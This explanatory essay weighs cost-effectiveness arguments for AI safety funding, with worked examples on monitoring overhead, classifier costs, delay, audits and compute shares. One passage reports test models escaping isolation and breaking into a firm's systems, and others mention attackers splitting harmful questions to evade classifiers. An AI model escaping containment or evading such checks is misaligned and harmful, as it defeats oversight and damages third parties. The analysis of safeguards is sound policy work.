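# Cost-effectiveness arguments for funding AI safety measures

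## What the arguments claim and the concepts they use

A cost-effectiveness argument for AI safety is a case for funding a measure because it does enough good for its price. The measure might be software that monitors a running AI system, a chip feature that reports the chip's location, or alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The funder might be a company, a government or a donor. The risks addressed range from ordinary security breaches to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

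Many advocates say little about a measure's benefits and focus on its price, pointing out that it is cheap compared with the cost of a single item, a large budget, or what people spend on something trivial.

### Three common forms

Advocates who use the unit-cost form argue that a measure adds little to the cost of each chip, query or training run. That addition is the measure's *unit cost*. Developers often give it as an *overhead* (or safety tax), which is the extra compute, money or time a system needs because of the measure, as a percentage of the activity covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an example from August 2026. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of what it covers, and the company does not intend to bill customers for it. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement-learning training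 (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, where these involve tools and models at least as capable as its Sol model. It also requires the monitoring whenever the stronger Astra model uses tools. Because the monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's computing, the company's total computing bill rises by less than 20%. OpenAI also called the added compute "meaningful", so a developer who publishes a unit cost is not always claiming that the measure is cheap.

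The budget-share form divides the cost by something much larger, such as AI companies' spending or GDP. The larger quantity is the *denominator*, and a *share argument* concludes that the measure deserves the money because the fraction is small. Some advocates apply it to a proposal (it would take only 1% of the budget), others to what the world already spends (it is only 0.1%, so it must be too little). Olson (2026) makes the second kind of argument in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into making systems more powerful. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* inverts the fraction and puts spending on AI capabilities at 1,000 times spending on alignment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the economic stakes of advanced AI, puts safety spending at close to zero percent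 of GDP and describes it as tiny even beside the AI industry's own research budget. It calls underinvestment "colossal", a conclusion that draws on its model as well as on the percentages.

In the comparison form, the advocate compares spending on safety with spending on something trivial. The best-known early example is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity "spends more on ice cream every year" than on "ensuring that the technologies ..." (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, 2020). People repeat the line in several versions. Ord himself used a shorter one at a later seminar, described in NTI's *Risky Business*, in which the neglected goal is "securing our long-term potential".

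The book's version covers only dangers from technology, while the seminar version has no such limit, so a listener could reasonably count all climate spending under it, which would greatly change the total. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord said that the total depends on what one counts, but that counting all climate spending would be unfair because most of it does not address the extreme scenarios that would threaten humanity's survival. Neither version is about AI alone. An advocate can still apply the book's version to AI safety, because AI safety spending is part of the total it describes, but the figures behind it date from around 2018, when one market estimate put ice-cream sales at about $60 billion.

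Ord's comparison with ice-cream spending corrects a misperception. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports a survey in which the median respondent guessed that 2% of global income goes to reducing the risk of extinction, and thought that 11% should. Two percent of world output is over $2 trillion a year, more than thirty times the ice-cream estimate. People who believe the world already spends that much have good reason to find Ord's sentence surprising.

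The argument does not establish how much to spend. When an interviewer asked what share of resources should go to protecting the long-term future, Ord said he did not know, because he could not tell how quickly returns would diminish. He suggested first matching what the world spends on ice cream and then going further, perhaps to one percent or a few percent of world product.

Ord's book also notes that the body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Unlike the comparison with ice cream, this one identifies an organisation that could receive the money. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to consistency, claiming that most countries' existing choices imply a willingness to give up at least a few percent of GDP to reduce the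 risk from AI. Advocates who point to military budgets reason similarly. Comparisons with other spending on safety are more informative than the one with ice cream, because they show how much a society spends on a danger it takes seriously.

### The missing premises

Written out in full, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. Smallness: the measure's cost is small next to some price, budget or other expense.
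2. Effectiveness: the measure works well enough that the harm it prevents is worth more than the measure costs.
3. Displacement: paying for the measure does not push out a better use of the same money.

Conclusion: someone should fund the measure.

If a measure would cost a small share of the payer's budget, that shows only that the payer can afford it, which is also true of many useless measures. Once an argument has established its claims about effectiveness and displacement, its conclusion follows whether the share is 1% or 50%, provided the payer has the money. A small share is still useful for answering the objection that a measure would ruin the company. It may also suggest that nobody has yet taken the easy opportunities, which is evidence for effectiveness and needs checking like any other evidence.

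Whether a safety measure is cheap is a separate question from whether it works, as a dispute over chips shows. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, includes measures to verify the location of advanced chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to a House committee that such legislation could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". A supporter who replies that the feature costs very little per chip answers the first objection but leaves open whether smugglers could defeat it. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) addresses both objections by calling for an analysis of the potential costs of chip security mechanisms and a recommended set that would be feasible, cost-effective and effective at detecting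 smuggling.

A calculation can also include an assumption about effectiveness that is easy to miss. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a future with risky AI to one in which society gives up a fraction of its consumption every year and a good outcome is certain. An ideal planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year for that certainty, even if the probability of doom were at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. However, no one offering alignment research guarantees a good outcome. The Stanford economist Charles Jones let effectiveness vary in his model of AI safety spending. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or the efforts did not work.

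The extinction survey also helps illustrate displacement. When asked about extinction alone, 62.7% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When American participants ranked eight issues against one another, extinction came behind healthcare, poverty and education. The difference shows how much easier it is to endorse a cause when nothing else is competing for the same funds, though public opinion does not settle how money is best spent.

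### The economic terms

The *total cost* of a measure is everything it costs society in a period, including staff time, delay and lost use, whoever pays. If a $10 part goes into each of five million chips, the unit cost is $10 and the parts cost $50 million altogether. The total cost is higher because it also includes engineers' time and the cost of late shipments.

*Average benefit* is the good done per dollar over all the dollars spent so far, while *marginal benefit* is the good done by the next dollar. Suppose the first $1 million pays for the first team to check whether a model can help with bioweapons, and the tenth million pays for a tenth team to repeat the check. The last million adds almost no benefit, but the average over all ten million is still fairly high. Funding decisions depend on the marginal benefit. Ord made this point about his own field in 2021, saying that researchers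 had been asking how to use another million dollars and that he had little idea how they would use a billion a year.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same money, compute or staff. A laboratory that assigns a thousand chips to monitoring gives up whatever those chips would otherwise have done, perhaps a safety experiment or *capability research*, which aims to make AI systems more able. Philosophers who compare causes often pick a standard alternative to measure opportunity cost. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends giving priority to the far future, uses the cost-effectiveness of antimalarial bednets as a rough upper bound on the near-term good a dollar can do.

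*Expected benefit* is the fall in the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of that harm. A measure that cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 2% has an expected benefit of $10 million, even though in most years nobody will be able to identify a loss it prevented.

To include deaths in such a calculation, governments use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the monetary value of preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones calculates that, at this value, society would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of one person's death. The VSL is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, and saving a life can cost far less.

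Two methods of analysis differ in the same way as those two quantities. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* gives a result per dollar in natural units, such as one death prevented per $5,000. *Cost-benefit analysis* values the result in dollars and subtracts the cost, so the same finding might become $10 million of benefit for $5,000. Cost-effectiveness analysis can rank measures that produce the same kind of result, but it cannot show whether even the best of them is worth buying. Cost-benefit analysis can show this, but it requires putting a dollar value on everything, including lives.

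A measure can do well in a cost-benefit analysis and still be a poor choice. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) raised this objection to a case for AI safety that used the $10 million value of a statistical life. The commenter noted that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less. The objection is about the other spending that AI safety funding would displace, and it doesn't dispute the expected benefit of AI safety.

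### The basic test

These terms combine into a rule with two conditions. Fund a measure if

(fall in probability × loss) > total cost,

and if no alternative does more good with the same money.

Dividing the total cost by the loss gives the *break-even risk reduction*, the fall in risk at which the expected benefit equals the cost. It is often the most useful number in the analysis, because an analyst can calculate it before anyone has a good estimate of how much the measure reduces risk.

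Suppose two measures are each aimed at a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Measure A takes 1% of a $700 billion budget, or $7 billion. Measure B takes half of a $10 million budget, or $5 million. A share argument makes A look like a bargain and B look extravagant.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its budget | 1% | 50% |
| Total cost | $7 billion | $5 million |
| Break-even fall in probability | 0.7 percentage points | 0.0005 percentage points |
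| Assumed fall in probability | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Expected benefit | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected benefit per dollar | $0.14 | $20 |

A removes ten times as much risk as B but still fails, because it costs 1,400 times as much. B returns twenty times its cost. The two percentages at the top of the table don't affect either result, because they only describe the budgets the money comes from.

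Now suppose that A lowers the probability by one percentage point. Its expected benefit rises to $10 billion, so it meets the first condition. B still does more per dollar, but that is no reason to reject A, because nobody can buy B 1,400 times. The second condition depends on the best other use of the whole $7 billion. If that use would yield less than $10 billion of benefit, the right answer is to fund both A and B.

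### Steps for judging an argument

1. Write down the measure, the payer and the period. Nobody can check "monitoring is cheap", but anyone with the accounts can check what a year of monitoring one model's tool use costs its developer.
2. Add up the total cost. Multiply the unit cost by the number of items, then add staff time, delay and lost use.
3. Find the denominator behind any percentage, and turn the percentage back into dollars.
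4. Estimate how far the measure lowers the probability of the harm, against what would happen without it. For an increase in existing spending, estimate the effect of the added money only.
5. Put a value on the loss, work out the break-even risk reduction, and see whether the estimate from step 4 lies above it. If that estimate is too vague to place, the break-even figure still shows how well the measure would have to work.
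6. Find out what the same money, compute or staff would otherwise do. The answer depends on the payer: money from a charitable foundation might have bought bednets, while money from an AI company might have bought more capability research.

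## Adding up the full cost of a safety measure

A unit cost is usually the only part of the bill that a developer publishes. The total for a given period, such as a year, has five parts:

total cost = fixed cost + (unit cost × volume) + staff time + useful requests wrongly blocked + delay

| Part | Who bears it first | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of building and testing the measure | The developer, and any outside testers who work unpaid | Invoices and hours worked, spread over the years the measure will last |
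| Unit cost × volume | The developer, or its customers if prices rise | Overhead × the cost of the computing that the measure covers |
| Staff time to run the measure | The developer | Hours × the value of what those people would otherwise have produced |
| Useful requests wrongly blocked | Users, and the developer if they leave | Number of requests × share wrongly blocked × value lost per block |
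| Delay | The developer, its customers and anyone else who would have benefited | Days × the daily value of whatever arrives late |

The fixed cost of a safety measure, which includes testing it, stays the same however many requests follow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across a whole set of forbidden questions. The paper estimates that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $470,000 of work. Anthropic tied payment to success, so much of that time may have gone unpaid, but the hours still belong in the total cost.

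Wages understate the cost of staff time when skilled people are scarce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, in the month before Fable 5 launched, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The cost of that move includes the work those people would otherwise have done. Anthropic also promised a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. At an assumed $400,000 per employee, each seat costs at least $1.7 million a year. Any engineers' wages already counted under fixed cost don't belong in staff time.

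### OpenAI's 20% overhead

To convert an overhead into dollars, an analyst has to know what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's 20% is a percentage of "the inference compute being monitored", according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during some kinds of training as well as when customers use a product. OpenAI therefore spends about another $20 million on monitoring for every $100 million of inference it monitors. The company adds that the cost varies substantially between workloads, so 20% would be a poor guide to any single training run.

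Some coverage made the figure sound much larger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported it correctly but then described the company as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to the task. Even if OpenAI monitored everything on the cluster, monitoring would take up only a sixth of it, because each 100 units of monitored work would add 20 units of monitoring. The Spanish technology site Xataka correctly explained that OpenAI was not claiming to devote 20% of its graphics processors, budget or researchers to alignment.

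The increase in the company's total computing is 20% multiplied by the share used for monitored inference. If that share is 30%, total computing rises by 6%, and if it is 5%, total computing rises by 1%. OpenAI's announcement does not give the share, so outsiders can calculate a range but not a dollar figure.

OpenAI's decision not to bill customers means that it pays first, but doesn't change the total cost. The company must still accept lower profits or give up some other use of the computing power.

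The 20% also leaves out most of what OpenAI did that summer, because it counts only the computing for one safety change. The company separately tightened the security of the systems in which it trains and tests models. It reported that this took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar amount.

### What happens to an estimate when overhead falls

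The measured overhead of a safety measure can go out of date within a year, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that the version they proposed for everyday use added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the successor added about 1% to the cost of inference and refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

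In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the original design with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it, which used about 50% more compute. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it and updated the underlying models and software, cutting compute by a factor of 5.4. A final redesign cut it by a further factor of 8. Starting from the original design's overhead of 23.7%, those steps give roughly 36%, then 7%, then 0.8%, which is close to the published figure of 1%.

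The overheads of the two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 and measured the 0.05% on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overhead is a fraction of what the guarded model costs to run, so a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of an expensive model would add more than 1% to the cost of a cheaper one.

A hypothetical example shows how such a fall affects the total cost. Each year, a developer spends $1 billion on the inference its classifiers cover and handles 10 billion requests. The fixed cost is $10 million a year, staff time costs $15 million a year, and each wrongly blocked request costs a user $2. The example ignores delay.

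| | 2025 rates | 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Computing (23.7%, then 1%) | $237 million | $10 million |
| Staff time | $15 million | $15 million |
| Requests wrongly blocked (0.38%, then 0.05%) | $76 million | $10 million |
| Total | $338 million | $45 million |

An opponent who still used the 2025 rates would overstate the cost more than sevenfold. An advocate who assumed the total had fallen as far as the overhead would also be wrong, because computing became about 24 times cheaper while the fixed cost and staff time did not change. Those two items rose from 7% of the total to more than half, so further savings on computing would barely lower it.

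Old estimates can also be too low because developers add measures as models become more capable, and each new measure starts with its own overhead. OpenAI announced its 20% figure seven months after Cunningham and colleagues published their results. OpenAI's system monitors AI agents that use tools, while Anthropic's classifiers look for requests about weapons, so the 1% figure for the classifiers can't be used to estimate the overhead of OpenAI's system.

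### Useful requests wrongly blocked

The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't apply to Anthropic's newer Fable 5 model either. Anthropic deliberately set that model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger margin for error than at any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the method but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

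Anthropic has since loosened the controls. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's own tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session under changes announced in September. Neither percentage shows how often the safeguards still interrupt users, which depends on the earlier rate. For example, an 85% cut would leave 1.5% of biology requests interrupted if the earlier rate was 10%, but only 0.15% if it was 1%.

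An analyst also needs to know how much value is lost each time the measure blocks a request, which depends on what the user gets instead. If a weaker model answers the request, the user loses only the difference in value between the two answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 in which the benchmarking company Vals AI sent refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. With this fallback, the system correctly answered 93.18% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%.

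The same change in scoring lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over all users can therefore look trivial while biologists and chemists bear most of the loss. It is better to estimate the blocking rate and the value lost separately for each group, then add up the results.

The developer eventually bears some of the users' loss. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If such a user moves to an equally good rival, the rival gains the sale that Anthropic loses, so society loses only the cost of switching and any protection the rival lacks.

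### Concentrating an expensive measure

Some measures would be far too expensive to apply to every action. For instance, a developer might have several independent models check each step of a task, at 100 times the normal cost. This would multiply the bill by 100 if the developer did it for every action, but would raise the bill by only about 10% if they did it for one action in 1,000. In that case, the 999 ordinary actions cost 999 units and the checked one costs 100, for a total of 1,099 units instead of 1,000.

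This reasoning answers a common objection to expensive safety measures, that a developer who pays for them will lose customers to a cheaper rival. A company may survive a 10% cost disadvantage where it could not survive paying 100 times as much. The general formula is:

increase in cost = cost of sorting + share selected × (cost multiple − 1)

The share selected has to be measured as a share of computing, which can differ greatly from the share of actions. The tasks that need the most care, such as changing a company's main database, may also be long. If each selected action uses ten times as much computing as the average action, then 0.1% of actions account for 1% of computing, and the increase is 99%.

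False alarms have the same effect, because a developer cannot select only the dangerous actions and has to select everything that looks dangerous. If one in ten of the selected actions is dangerous, the developer again pays for 1% of the computing and the bill roughly doubles.

An intermediate version of Cunningham and colleagues' system used a cheap classifier to sort all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a better one. This was affordable because the better classifier cost only about three times as much. If a process cost 100 times as much as an ordinary action, using it on 10% of traffic would make the total cost almost eleven times as large. A developer would have to select far less traffic, and would then miss more dangerous requests.

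In the same system, the cheap first check made up about 77% of the total cost because it ran on everything. The final version avoided most of that expense by using a detector that reuses the main model's calculations. Sorting can therefore be almost free when the developer knows what kind of danger to look for and can train a detector to recognise it.

Missed actions are a more serious problem for the argument, because the 10% figure assumes that the selected actions include the dangerous ones. Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its most advanced models and their main reinforcement-learning runs. It did not monitor every run that used tools. In July, models that it was testing for offensive cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. Tests of that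 kind are in neither of the two categories it focused on. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was monitoring that test, so the breach is only suggestive evidence that it had selected the wrong work. It responded in August by widening the coverage.

Deliberate evasion makes selection even harder. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful question across a long piece of code so that each part looked harmless. A filter that judges actions one at a time could send every part to the cheaper option.

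Concentration is more convincing when a developer arranges the work so that dangerous actions can happen in only a few places. Most companies already do this with money, giving a few employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request. A developer could likewise let only closely checked AI agents alter important databases or start large training runs. It would then know which actions to check, because no other agent would have permission to perform them. But the barriers around the other agents have to hold, and building them costs money, which the 10% leaves out. OpenAI's stronger isolation of its research systems was one such barrier, and was part of what the company said had come at great cost.

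### The cost of delay

OpenAI's August 2026 pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the pause did not cover all research or training, or any customer-facing products. Because OpenAI kept selling its existing products, any lost revenue comes from releasing new models later.

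A two-week pause in training may not delay a launch by two weeks. If the launch would have had to wait for safety tests anyway, the date might not move at all. If the launch does slip, the loss to the company depends on when a newer model replaces the delayed one. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, probably too short to earn back the research spending of the four months before its launch.

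Suppose a new model earns an extra $10 million a day, after the cost of running it, for 120 days. If rivals will make it obsolete on a fixed date, a two-week delay costs the company 14 days of those earnings, or $140 million. If the whole 120 days start two weeks later instead, the company loses only two weeks' interest on $1.2 billion. At 10% a year, that is less than $5 million, about a thirtieth of the cost in the first case.

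Idle computing would add to the loss, but OpenAI seems to have found other work for much of its hardware. On August 7, the company restricted where staff could run Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total shrank by only about 2%. These figures cover one week and one type of training. They do not cover the earlier restrictions of July 20, after which OpenAI used much less computing for reinforcement learning. Even if processors stay busy, the company loses value when the substitute work is worth less than the work it replaced.

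Society's loss, a separate calculation, is what people would have gained from the new model beyond what they can already do with existing ones, minus the cost of running it. Suppose that users value the improvement at $40 million a day and pay $15 million for it, and the developer spends $5 million a day running it. For each day of delay, users lose the $25 million they would have gained after paying, and the developer loses $10 million in earnings. Society therefore loses $35 million a day, or $490 million over two weeks. Adding the developer's lost revenue of $15 million a day to the users' full $40 million would count the payments twice and ignore the running costs. If users can buy a similar improvement from a rival in the meantime, society's loss is much smaller, although the developer's may not be.

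A delay can also have benefits. OpenAI spent the pause securing its research systems and testing them against simulated attacks, which may have prevented another breach. Extra time might also help governments and other companies prepare for a more capable model. These gains belong in the measure's expected benefit, and subtracting them from the cost of delay as well would count them twice.

The benefit of extra time also depends on what other developers do. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so the pause may have delayed OpenAI's models without much delaying the most capable models available to the public. OpenAI also continued capability research on the processors it moved to other models, and presented this as evidence that computing is flexible. The Next Web observed in a later article, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum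 speed*, that the same numbers also measure how much a restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. The easier it is to redirect the computing, the less the restriction costs and the less it slows AI development as a whole.

### Compliance and audits

Laws impose costs of the same five kinds. Illinois's SB 315, a law on advanced AI enacted in 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. No developer has yet paid for one of these audits, so an estimate has to start from the duties in the law.

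The auditor's fee is the most visible cost. Skadden says the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has conflict-of-interest requirements. Both conditions reduce the number of firms that can compete for the work, which is likely to raise the fee.

The developer's staff will also spend time on the audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, which slows the work. The auditor must explain any material departure from the law, recommend improvements and assess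 the developer's internal controls in detail. Outside the audit, the developer must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates for those who use it and quarterly summaries for directors.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. An auditor's time costs $1.5 million for 3,000 hours at $500 an hour. The developer's staff time costs another $1 million for 5,000 hours at $200 an hour, and two people to run the reporting channel might cost $600,000. The total is $3.1 million a year for each developer. An estimate that included only the auditor's fee would leave out more than half of that.

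Even the $3.1 million excludes the cost of fixing whatever the auditor finds, which could be the largest item if it means rebuilding a security system or postponing a release. It also excludes the state's spending on enforcement and the risk that secrets leak through the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a representative of the industry group TechNet, who objected before the bill passed that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". If a developer cannot predict how an auditor will judge it, it may pay for more documentation and legal advice than the law requires.

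An estimate can also attribute too much cost to Illinois's SB 315. Skadden describes the Act as generally following the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires an independent audit. A developer that already publishes safety documents for those two states would bear most of the cost of those documents without SB 315. The cost of SB 315 is what it adds, mainly the audit and stronger protections for employees who report problems.

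## Reading a percentage: share of which budget

An advocate who gives a measure's cost as a share of a budget has many budgets to choose from. Suppose someone proposes to spend $1 billion a year on AI safety. The table divides that sum by six quantities.

| Denominator | Size | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP | just over $30 trillion | 0.003% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 0.14% |
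| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | $68 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 22% |
| Budget of the US government's AI testing institute | $10 million | 10,000% |

The proposal is the same in every row, but the last percentage is about three million times the first.

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The total for the four companies comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which added up their guidance at the end of October. The total was a little over $640 billion in January, and Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put it at up to $725 billion in April. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers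 were late in delivering capacity. That delay at one company changed the total by five times the cost of the whole safety proposal, which is good evidence that the four companies could afford $1 billion between them.

It is weaker evidence about anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the four, but they rent much of their computing from companies that are, so adding the two laboratories' computing bills to the four companies' capital spending would count some of the same chips twice.

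The revenue rows show how fast a denominator can go out of date. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, while Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The proposal would take more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue based on the last full year, but 1.5% based on the latest quarter.

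Even the 1.5% is a poor guide to whether Anthropic could easily pay, because most of its revenue goes to running the business. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Spending an extra $250 million per quarter would have cut the profit by about 26% and increased the loss by about 44%.

The institute in the last row is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. Its $10 million annual budget is a rough figure, mentioned in passing in the notes to a podcast, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. If it is about right, $1 billion is a hundred times CAISI's annual budget, or 10,000%. CAISI probably could not spend that much well in a single year, since it would have to hire and house a hundred times as many people. The percentage does not measure whether the government can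 afford the money.

### Staff and funding today

Counts of the people and money already devoted to AI safety have the same problem, because each covers a different group. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion piece from March 2026, puts the number of people working on safety at AI companies at "just a few hundred". Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical roles and 500 in other roles such as policy. McAleese also counted people at universities and charities, so the two figures are compatible.

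The few hundred work at several companies, so dividing them by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September 2026 would not give a share of Anthropic's staff. Any such share would also change quickly. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, so a safety team that doubled in that time would have fallen by about a quarter as a share of staff.

Philanthropic totals are harder to estimate, partly because donors announce money over different periods. Open Philanthropy, long the largest donor in the field and now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research, and said it could spend much more if it received enough good applications. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", but gave no yearly schedule or split between the two, so adding it to the $40 million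 would not produce a meaningful annual total.

The UK government has been a larger funder than the US government. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised funding of about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Adding CAISI's $10 million brings the total to roughly $100 million a year, a tenth of the hypothetical proposal. This total leaves out government research grants and other countries' institutes.

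### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

A laboratory can use its own records to answer the narrower question of how much of its research effort goes to safety. The most detailed public answer so far is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic reported its compute allocation partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

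Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week, which Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives as 13–20 July, went to safety. It also estimated that safety received about 12% of a smaller total, the compute used that week for research and development that AI itself carried out.

The two percentages together imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If it had used much more, the 12% of its compute that went to safety would have exceeded 6% of all research compute, which was safety's total share. Safety's share of the research that people led must also have been below 6%, because its share of AI-driven research was above that.

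Anthropic called both estimates conservative. Soni, reporting for Reuters, explains that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The effect of that rule depends on how much of this shared work there is. Suppose 6% of compute went to work that was mainly about safety and another 10% served both aims equally. Anthropic's method would give a safety share of 6%, splitting the shared work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%.

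The share of compute spent on safety also understates safety research that depends mainly on people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this, noting that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A team that designs tests for deception in a finished model may need far fewer chips than a team that trains the next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes also tracking how researchers divide their time, which would help fill this gap.

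Counting spending on staff as well as compute might still change the overall percentage very little. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers. Safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the researchers, or $800 million in all. That is 7.3% of the combined budget, because compute makes up most of it. All three percentages are correct, and a critic might quote the 6%, a recruiter the 20% and an accountant the 7.3%.

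A single week may also be unusual. If safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute and a large training run pushes capability work from 54 units to 94, safety's share falls from 10% to 6%. Anthropic plans to keep publishing such figures and to let outside evaluators check them, which would show whether the July week was typical.

### How two news reports changed the meaning

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Monitoring is only one kind of safety work. Even if the phrase means only monitoring, the figures can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, which has a different denominator. They therefore don't show that OpenAI monitors its systems two or three times as heavily.

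The phrase "computing resources" is also ambiguous, because it could include the computing that serves customers. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the 6% correctly but took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute. On that reading, the 12% measures how far Anthropic has automated its research, rather than anything about safety. Soni, Business Today and Globes treat the 12% as safety's share of AI-driven research. The mistake is easy to make because both readings involve AI-driven research and make 12% a plausible figure.

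A writer can avoid both errors by defining the percentage as compute used for safety within AI-driven research divided by all compute used for AI-driven research. This wording is clumsy but unambiguous.

### What a share can and cannot show

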